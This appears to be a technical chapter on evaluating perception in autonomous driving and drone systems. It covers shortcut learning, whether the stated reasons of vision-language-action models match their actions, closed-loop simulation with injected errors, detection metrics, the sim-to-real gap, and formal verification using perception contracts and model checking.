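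Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could recover the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When they changed that activity to represent a flipped piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The result shows that the approach can work, but Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, so the approach may not work on a scene such as a valley full of trucks and trees.

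### Right answers from the wrong cues

These methods are useful because networks often learn shortcuts. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and placed them on other backgrounds. Image classifiers did better than chance from the background alone. With the most misleading backgrounds they could find, the classifiers got up to 87.5% of images wrong even though they could classify the object itself correctly. That figure is a worst case, but a drone trained mostly on images of trucks parked on roads could similarly misclassify a truck in a field.

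A driving policy can use the car's own motion as a shortcut. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) cites work showing that policies without any perception can look competitive when testers compare their planned paths with recorded human driving in nuScenes. A car travelling straight at 50 km/h will usually still be doing so three seconds later, so a policy that continues the current motion often comes close to the human's path, even though it would not stop for a pedestrian. A good score on this comparison therefore doesn't show that a planner uses its cameras, but the missing-input tests described earlier can quickly check whether it does.

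### Whether stated reasons match actions

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation before they plan a path, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". These explanations appear to give testers a readable account of what the model perceived and decided, which an end-to-end system lacks. The account is only useful if it matches the action, and how well it does so varies widely between models.

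*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compared the stated speed decisions of a model called MindDrive with its planned paths. It sorted both into four classes: stop, slow down, keep speed and accelerate. A change of more than 1 m/s over the next three seconds counted as slowing down or accelerating. The stated decision and the path disagreed in 83.5% of frames. In one case, the stated decision in five frames was to keep a slow or moderate speed while the planned path was to accelerate, and MindDrive then hit a pedestrian.

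The disagreement was much smaller, at 19.8%, when Zhang and colleagues asked only whether the model was yielding, meaning slowing down or stopping. Many of the mismatches must therefore be between classes such as "keep speed" and "accelerate", which matter less for safety. In a separate set of recorded scenes, when the statement and the path conflicted, the statement was wrong 71% of the time and the path 13%. A tester who relied on the statements would have judged MindDrive a worse driver than it was.

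Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to follow its stated decision, and the mismatch between that decision and the model's plan was 1.8%, though only on ten routes. The car's actual speed still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The car makes a new plan at every step, so it rarely carries out any one plan in full. Testers should compare the stated decision with both the plan and the motion that followed.

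Statements about direction can be just as unreliable. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes where a model stated that it would go left or right and checked which side its planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
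| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For Nvidia's two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance. The measure may explain part of this, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right may still end on the right. But a bend should affect "left" and "right" statements about equally, and for Alpamayo-1.5 the typical end points for the two kinds of statement were only 1 cm apart.

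### Whether stated reasons cause actions

A model's written reason can match its action without influencing it, since both may depend on the same image. To test for influence, researchers replace the written reason, keep the images the same, and check whether the path changes. This works like the substitution experiment, except that researchers replace a sentence instead of the object list.

Manalu and colleagues rewrote the reasons given by four models so that they stated a different decision. They subtracted the effect of rewording alone and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 m more than rewording did, about 19% of the 3.28 m shift caused by blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and another model, ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler than when they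 changed its meaning. So although AutoVLA's statements usually matched its direction, their content had little influence on its path.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in ORION. Its statements about speed agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, but its planned path responded to the text and not to its meaning. The researchers took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another run, which shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path in 81.4% of steps. Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it in 90.4% of steps and by nearly twice as much.

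Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Its agreement fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car, partly because it braked early and its text still called for braking when the vehicle was already crawling. But its reasons did influence its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, although the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 m less than normal in six seconds. A tester who measured only agreement would have trusted the wrong model's statements.

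That influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it generated its own reasons. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The trials took place in the CARLA simulator, whose images differ from those of the real roads on which Nvidia trained the model. The model may therefore have relied on the text more than it would on a real road, and Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

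Testers can also check the statements as descriptions of the scene. Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, and the model's new reasons consistently stopped mentioning it. This is good evidence that those reasons depended on the images, although the new path did not always follow the new reason. ORION did worse on a simpler check. When it mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than 10 m away, it gave the right colour only 54% of the time. The meaning of ORION's text has little effect on its driving, so that figure doesn't show how often it would run a red light. In a model like Alpamayo-1.5, the same mistake could affect braking.

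## Simulation of the whole system

A car that misreads the colour of a traffic light may brake anyway, or it may correct the mistake in the next image. To find out what an error causes, testers have to let the system act on it. Closed-loop simulation lets them do this in a computer-generated world. For the drone, the simulator generates the image the camera would capture from the drone's current position. The drone's own software processes the image and chooses an action. The simulator then moves the drone and generates the next image of the valley from the new position.

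Testers can also put real equipment in the loop. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software runs in a simulated world, from hardware-in-the-loop tests, which add physical parts such as the onboard computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car reacts to virtual surroundings. These labels don't specify which parts are real, so a test report should list the real parts. A simulation can easily hide timing faults. In the braking test in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), the simulator applies each action in the same time step as the image it is based on, so slow perception doesn't affect the result, even if the detector needs three seconds per image.

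The behaviour of other road users matters too. Testers can replay recorded traffic, which is realistic and repeatable, but the recorded vehicles don't react to the car under test (*DriveE2E*, 2025). *REINS* (2026) found that when nearby vehicles in recorded highway traffic reacted instead of following their recorded paths, one planner's collision rate rose from 12.8% to 15.4%, and another's from 6.1% to 6.9%.

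### Simulated signals and injected errors

Testers can connect the simulated world to the system at two points. They can simulate raw sensor signals, such as camera images and lidar points, and run the whole perception pipeline on them. Or they can take the true object list from the simulator, add errors to it, and pass it directly to the decision logic.

Simulated sensor signals can expose errors that nobody predicted. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) examined 1,200 simulated runs of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and found 11 with bad outcomes, eight of them collisions. In one, Apollo failed to detect a deer at an intersection and hit it. Apollo did not crash when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer. But simulating sensors takes a lot of computing, and the result applies to real driving only if Apollo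 would also miss a real deer.

Injecting errors tests how the decision logic handles a given mistake, whatever caused it. Simulating them takes little compute, but it can't show how often the mistake occurs. Testers used to give the planner perfect information, which *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) describes as the usual practice. The paper shows scenes in which a planner avoided every collision with perfect information but crashed with realistic errors.

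Testers can make the errors realistic with a perception error model, which *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines as a simulator component that reproduces perception errors without modelling the sensors. To build one, testers run the real perception pipeline on labelled recordings, measure how often it misses or misplaces objects at each distance, and put those rates into the model. Some of these models can only alter objects that exist in the scene. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models may never produce a phantom object, so testers can't use them to check whether a car brakes for one.

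### How much error braking can bear

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped truck. Full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. Its decision logic brakes fully once the truck appears to be 36 m away, which leaves 11 m to spare. Testers first run the simulation with perfect perception to confirm that the car stops in time. They then increase one perception error at a time until the car hits the truck.

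If the car receives ten object lists a second and uses only the latest, each missed detection at the moment when braking should begin costs 2 m. The car stops in time as long as

overestimate of distance + 20 m/s × delay + 2 m × missed detections ≤ 11 m

The table gives the largest error of each kind that the car can tolerate when no other error is present. At 30 m/s the car needs about 56 m to stop, so the example assumes that it starts braking at 67 m, which again leaves a margin of 11 m.

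| Error | Limit at 20 m/s | Limit at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Truck appears farther away than it is | 11 m | 11 m |
| Delay | 0.55 s | 0.37 s |
| Missed detections in a row | 5 | 3 |

These limits do not hold when errors occur together. At 20 m/s, an overestimate of 5 m, a delay of 0.2 s and two missed detections are each less than half of their respective limits. Together they use up 13 m, and the car hits the truck at about 20 km/h. Testers therefore have to increase the errors together as well as one at a time.

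The pattern of misses matters as much as their number. If a detector has a random 30% chance of missing each truck in each image, the probability that it misses the same truck in six consecutive images is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. But if 30% of trucks are white against a bright sky and the detector misses those trucks in every image, the car crashes into all of them. Recall is 70% in both cases, but an error model that draws each miss independently would make the detector in the second case look about 400 times safer than it is.

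Real controllers can also brake later than the missed detections alone would explain. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead vanish from the perceived picture for more than 0.4 s. Emergency braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. In those runs, the controller treated the vehicle as a new one when it reappeared. The car in the example would travel 12 m during a 0.6 s delay, which is 1 m more than it has to spare. Testers should therefore measure the braking delay directly rather than infer it from the number of missed detections.

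Some errors reduce the safety margin without causing a crash. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights and injected one of six kinds of error into about half of them. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, delays and errors in angle all made collisions significantly more likely. A linear drift in position did not, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. A team that counted only crashes would have judged the drift harmless, although it could cause a crash in denser traffic.

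How much perception error a system can tolerate also depends on its planner. *REINS* added random noise to what two planners observed on a simulated highway. With noise equal to 10% of each quantity's normal spread, collisions rose from 5.7% to 8.1% of runs for its own planner and from 12.8% to 19.9% for a rival. The paper concludes that its planner degrades more slowly. That is true in percentage points, but the relative increases are much closer, at 42% and 55%. A requirement such as "position error below 2 m" therefore applies only to the planner used in the tests, and testers have to repeat the simulations if the planner is replaced.

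### Scores that reflect the task

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so researchers have looked for scores on recorded data that give more weight to the errors that affect driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed comparing the plans that result from the detector's objects with those that result from the true ones. They trained a neural network to predict where the car would be over the next four seconds, as probabilities on a grid. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured the difference at each time step as

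Σ p(true) × ln [p(true) / p(detected)]

where the sum runs over all positions on the grid. The score, called PKL, adds up these differences over the time steps, and a perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose there are only two positions, one for driving on and one for stopping, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given the true objects. A phantom car straight ahead changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125) = 1.15. A phantom car behind might change them to 0.88 and 0.12, which gives 0.002. Average precision would penalise both phantoms about equally.

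Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL ranked differently from the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. In 79% of 730 responses, people's judgment of which errors were more dangerous matched PKL's ranking. This supports the idea, but the study measured opinions rather than crashes, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

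PKL depends on a planner, so changing the planner can change the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner. Other scores need no planner. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) check whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. A box 5 m too far away fails, and in the braking example this error uses up nearly half of the margin. A box 5 m too close can pass, and in the same example it only makes the car brake early.

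Early braking is also risky because a following driver may not expect it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore rates both false and missed objects by the effort needed to avoid them. In one example, a tracker reported a false object about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds.

### Whether detection scores predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) made what they describe as the first direct comparison of detection scores with driving. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and again at the end, which gave them 16 to compare. Each drove the same 36 routes in the CARLA simulator with the same tracker and planner. The car received the true lane and traffic-light states, so differences in driving came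 from the detectors. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the driving results, along with figures that Liao and colleagues report from their own earlier closed-loop simulations.

| Score on recorded data | Driving score (Schreier) | Collisions (Schreier) | Collision rate (Liao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
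| Average difference between plans | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |
| nuScenes Detection Score with Liao's coverage check | – | – | 0.93 |

Ordinary detection scores predicted driving performance fairly well in both studies. They also take much less time to obtain. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate them for a detector, compared with three days to drive the routes. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96, but lowered average precision's correlation with the driving score, which also rewards progress along the route.

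The studies disagree about scores designed around the task. Comparing plans should work best according to Philion's argument, but it did worst in Schreier's experiment. Schreier and colleagues measured the distance between planned paths, though, and did not test PKL itself. Liao's score did better than the standard ones, but its designers ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

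None of these rankings is certain. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the evidence is even weaker because half of the detectors were earlier versions of the others. A high correlation across very different detectors is also little help in choosing between two good ones. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that deliberately chosen errors can make a planner break driving rules while the detection score stays high.

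End-to-end systems may produce no object list to score, so researchers compare their planned paths on recorded data with their closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems scored on both NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. Across seven systems, closeness to the human driver's path did not significantly predict closed-loop driving. NAVSIM's overall score combines measures of collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight systems, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score. The collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45, but its values ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, and a correlation of 0.45 across eight systems could easily be chance.

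The SafeDrive system scored best on the collision measure but ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. The study attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the same study, the Bench2Drive rules used for these figures exclude slow driving from the driving score.

*iPad* (2025), named after the driving model it introduces, found that measures of collision safety on recorded data correlated negatively with closed-loop results across 20 saved versions of the model. It suggests that this is partly because the recorded vehicles do not react. If the tested car brakes gently, it may be scored as about to be hit from behind, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Teams should therefore use scores on recorded data to discard weak candidates, then run the rest in closed loop.

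### Checking the simulator against reality

All these correlations are between one computer test and another. A simulator that is too easy creates false confidence, and one that is wrong in other ways makes engineers spend time on faults that don't exist. Testers check for both problems by running the same scene in reality and in simulation. Similar-looking images are not enough, because a detector may react to details that people don't notice.

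Suppose the drone's detector finds the truck in 80 of 100 real scenes and in 80 of their 100 simulated copies. The 20 scenes it misses in simulation may still not be the same 20 it misses in reality.

| | Finds truck in simulation | Misses truck in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds truck in reality | 65 | 15 |
| Misses truck in reality | 15 | 5 |

The simulator reproduces only five of the 20 real misses, and its other 15 misses occur in scenes where the real system missed nothing. Since the simulator misses in 20% of scenes, it would have reproduced about four real misses by choosing scenes at random. Testers who use it to find the cause of real failures would mostly study the wrong scenes.

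This limits what a small gap in average scores can show. *RealEngine* (2025) rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and gave planners either the real or the simulated sensor data. It defines the gap as

|real score − simulated score| / the larger of the two

and reports about 1%. That is a good result, but errors in different scenes may partly cancel in it. The planners also did not control the car in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether small differences build up over a drive.

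A stricter check compares the detections themselves. It matters most for views that the original camera never recorded, because in a closed loop the car may leave the recorded path. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructed scenes from a car's front camera alone and rendered them from the position of the front-left camera. It then ran the same detector on the rendered images and the real ones from that camera, and measured how well the detected boxes agreed. Testers can't easily check such views without a second real camera.

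Testers also need to know which part of the simulator causes a difference between the simulated and real drives. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) rebuilt scenes from many small translucent blobs fitted to recorded sensor data. The researchers re-ran 50 recorded clips, in which a car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in ahead of it, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real path. Simulated sensors, traffic and vehicle motion could all have contributed to the drift, so the researchers repeated the runs with perception results from the real drive in place of the simulated sensors. Any extra drift in the runs with simulated sensors then pointed to those sensors as the cause.

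*Cam2Sim* (2026) used the same kind of reconstruction inside CARLA. A camera-based driving model's behavior was closer to its real-road behavior in the reconstruction than with CARLA's standard graphics, but the test covered only one urban scenario and one model.

Few studies trace how a difference between simulated and real images affects a test's outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. Even these 61 did not necessarily show that a difference in the images had changed a test's result.

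### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator can be useful without being exactly right. If the simulated system tends to do badly on the same missions as the real one, the simulator can show whether the real trials happened to be easy or hard. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate an average result in the real world.

Testers carry out n real trials, simulate each of them, and run k further simulations. The estimate is

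real average − β × (simulated average of the same n trials − simulated average of the k others)

The weight β that gives the smallest variance, and the variance that results, are

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated)

variance = Var(real)/n × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²]

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same trial.

Suppose the drone flies 40 real missions, and its reported truck positions are off by 32 m on average. Simulated copies of these missions give 30 m, and 360 other simulated missions give 26 m. The real missions were apparently harder than usual. If real and simulated errors both have a standard deviation of 10 m and ρ is 0.9, β is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate is

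32 − 0.81 × (30 − 26) ≈ 28.8 m

The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 3.1 m to 1.6 m. The simulator's results are 2 m too optimistic, but this constant error cancels in the subtraction. The table shows how many real missions would be needed to get the same precision without simulation.

| Correlation between real and simulated results | 40 real missions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 148 |
| 0.7 | 72 |
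| 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0 | 40 |

More simulation helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.9, the 40 real missions combined with unlimited simulated ones would provide at most as much information as about 210 real missions alone.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving through intersections, using 138 real episodes, their simulated copies and 781 further simulations. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 episodes. The researchers all work at Nvidia and used an internal simulator, so other teams should measure their own correlation before expecting a similar reduction.

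The gain almost vanished in a test of a four-legged robot. Real and simulated errors in its speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 real trials, and the variance was only about 6% lower. Luo and colleagues claim that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure appears to ignore the 50 training trials, since running about 6% more tests would lower the variance by the same 6%.

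The method also assumes that all the trials come from the same mix of conditions. If the 360 extra missions took place mainly in easy valleys, the 4 m difference in the example would reflect the choice of valleys, and the correction would make the drone look better than it is. The formulas describe an average, so they don't show how bad the worst missions are, and they help little with rare failures. If the drone succeeds in all 40 real missions, the results don't vary, so testers can't tell whether the missions it fails in simulation are the ones it would fail in the field.

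## Mathematical proofs about perception and control

A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, whereas trials and simulations cover only the situations that testers run, so a proof can rule out failures too rare to appear in a trial. For example, an engineer can prove that a lift's software never starts the motor while the doors are open, because "motor on" and "doors open" are both values in that software.

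Proving that a car recognises pedestrians is much harder. The software receives millions of pixel values, and no formula defines which patterns of values are a pedestrian. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise rule of this kind. Researchers therefore have no definition against which to prove the network correct. Instead, they prove something weaker about the network, assume a limit on its errors, or replace it in the proof with measured error rates.

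### Small changes to one image

A classifier is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of the original ones:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then answer(x′) = answer(x)

Testers can state this property without defining a pedestrian. It resembles a relation test, but a proof covers every permitted change at once. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values. If each can rise or fall by up to two brightness levels, there are 5³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

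Instead of trying these images one by one, a proof tool calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels, x and y, and reports a truck if this score is positive:

x + y − 3 × max(0, x − y) − 0.25

Both pixels start at 0.5 and can each change by up to 0.1. The sum x + y is then at least 0.8, and max(0, x − y) is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05. This bound doesn't show whether the score can be negative, because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The sum is smallest when both pixels are 0.4, and then their difference is zero.

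The tool therefore splits the problem at x = 0.5. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the score is at least 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.25. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.05. The score is positive in both ranges, so no permitted change can hide the truck. A large network may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading tools compete. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A typical set might contain 100 images with 3.6 minutes for each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter limits with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. The report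 lists 13 tools. Eight teams took part a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The 2026 benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. The drone's image, at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, has 36 million colour values, nearly 12,000 times as many as a CIFAR-100 photograph. Tools may have proved little about the networks in the benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues still call verification "an open problem".

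A successful proof applies to only one image, so a thousand images need a thousand proofs. Like a relation test, it doesn't show that the answer is right. It also doesn't usually cover fog or a ten-pixel shift, which can change many pixel values by far more than ε.

Rounding can also make the running network behave differently from the proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that many tools reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them, so results very close to the boundary can differ. Compressing the network after the proof changes its numbers much more than rounding does, so the compressed network needs a new proof.

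### A contract between perception and control

In a perception contract, engineers set a limit on how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, rather than trying to prove anything about pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) divides the contract into two conditions. Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe for every estimate within the limit, which engineers can prove. Conformance means that the network's estimates stay within the limit, which engineers usually need test data to show.

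Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline of a taxiway. A network estimates its distance d from the centreline, with distances to the right counted as positive. Once a second, the controller steers the aircraft back by half the estimated distance, while wind can push it up to 1 m either way. If the estimate is wrong by e, the next position is

new d = d − ½(d + e) + wind = ½d − ½e + wind

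In the worst case, the aircraft is at the edge and both the error and the wind push it outwards:

|new d| ≤ 4 + ½|e| + 1

This is at most 8 m as long as the error is at most 6 m, so an aircraft that is on the taxiway now will still be on it a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Testers could find a similar tolerance through simulator trials, but the proof covers every possible sequence of errors and gusts within the limits.

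The limit can also depend on position. Repeating the calculation for any d gives |e| ≤ 14 − |d|, so the controller tolerates an error of 14 m on the centreline but only 6 m at the edge.

The engineers now need evidence about the network. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images of the taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on 11,108 images, in which TaxiNet's position estimates were wrong by about 1.2 m on average. That average is well below 6 m, but the contract limits every individual error. The aircraft was 4.8 to 8 m right of the centreline in 629 of the images, and TaxiNet placed it within 1.6 m of the centreline in 151 of those. If the aircraft was 8 m out in any of the 151, the error was at least 6.4 m, which breaks the example's contract.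 If it was 5 m out, the error was at most 6.6 m, which is within the 9 m the contract allows there. The published position bands are too wide to show how many of the 151 errors broke the contract.

Test data can support a claim such as "99% of estimates are within the limit", at a stated confidence level. But at one estimate a second, a ten-minute taxi produces 600 estimates, so about six would break the contract. The proof no longer guarantees anything after the first breach, although the aircraft may well stay on the taxiway.

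Miao and colleagues tested a car whose perception met its contract only most of the time. In the CARLA simulator, the car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when it used the true positions, but when two neural networks estimated the positions, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had rain and fog, it hit the vehicle or left its lane.

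The researchers then used the contract in reverse. They trained another network on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. Given an estimate, this network produces a set of true states that could have led to it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the vehicle ahead appears to be 20 m away but could be as close as 12 m, the controller acts as if it were 12 m away. The car provably stays safe if the true state is in the set, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and the ranking of states by danger is correct.

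This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes missing from the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

One of the three controllers had nine of those 12 failures and another had none, although all three drove in the same weather with the same perception software. Breaches of the contract may therefore explain only part of the result, and how a controller reacts to a breach probably matters too.

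### A table of errors in place of the network

A contract doesn't account for how likely each permitted error is, so it can't be used to calculate the probability of a failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that probability for TaxiNet by replacing the camera and network with tables of measured error rates. This is their table for heading, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the taxiway's direction.

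| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

A second table covers position. The researchers combined the two tables with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The aircraft fails if it moves more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from the taxiway's direction.

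Suppose it starts on the centreline, pointing straight. TaxiNet gets the position right with a probability of 84% but reports a heading to the left with a probability of 30%. Both happen together about 26% of the time, and the controller then steers right to correct a fault that doesn't exist. Other combinations of errors raise the chance of a needless right turn to 27%. In this coarse model, one turn moves the aircraft into the next band to the right and points it right. From there, the chance of another right turn, which exceeds the 35-degree limit, is about 3.7%. The chance of failing this way within two steps is therefore

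0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 1%

A program called a model checker adds up all such paths. It uses only the tables, so the size of the network doesn't matter. One calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. When Păsăreanu and colleagues added confidence intervals for the measured rates, they could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

The model assumes that errors in position and heading are independent of each other and that each new error depends only on where the aircraft is. If a shadow can cause the same false heading twice in a row, the estimated 3.7% chance of a second wrong turn could be much too low.

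TaxiNet never placed an aircraft on the left when the aircraft was in the rightmost band, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But zero errors in 629 images are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues' own position table includes eight images in which TaxiNet mistook left for right, although they write that it doesn't make this mistake.

The tables also mix images taken in different light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) separated the bright images from the dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet estimated a heading to the left more often (621 images) than the correct one (499).

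The researchers built one error table for each kind of light and calculated the chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps. In the calculation, the aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise in the worst possible position.

| Light | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
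| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and leaves out much of the risk in the dark. It also implies that the light can change at random from one step to the next, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway.

Because each stretch has its own calculation, testers can combine the results without starting again. If the chance of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each stretch in a condition for which this limit still holds, the chance of failure over k stretches is at most

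1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches with ε = 0.01, this gives a risk of at most 9.6% over ten stretches. For bright and dark stretches in any order, Watson and colleagues proved the rule with ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 97% over ten stretches and is of little practical use. They acknowledge that the rule can overstate the risk and that their coarse models make the absolute figures unreliable. The comparisons are more useful. In their second case, a simulated race car failed in up to 34% of runs with four left turns but only 7% with four right turns, so its engineers should work on left turns first.

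### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee holds only while the system's errors in operation match those measured in testing. If snow covers the centreline, the calculation is still correct, but only for an aircraft that sees a clear taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Separate error tables for bright and dark conditions relax this assumption, but only for conditions that someone anticipated and photographed.

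In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well the assumption holds. They first replace each error rate with an interval. If a network misreads 20 of 200 images from one position, for example, the table might contain 6% to 15% instead of 10%. The model checker then uses the worst rates within the intervals. The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with a minimum chance of success, such as "with 95% confidence in the data, the chance of success is at least 69%".

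Next, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the old intervals. Wider intervals raise this probability but weaken the guarantee, because the model checker can use worse error rates.

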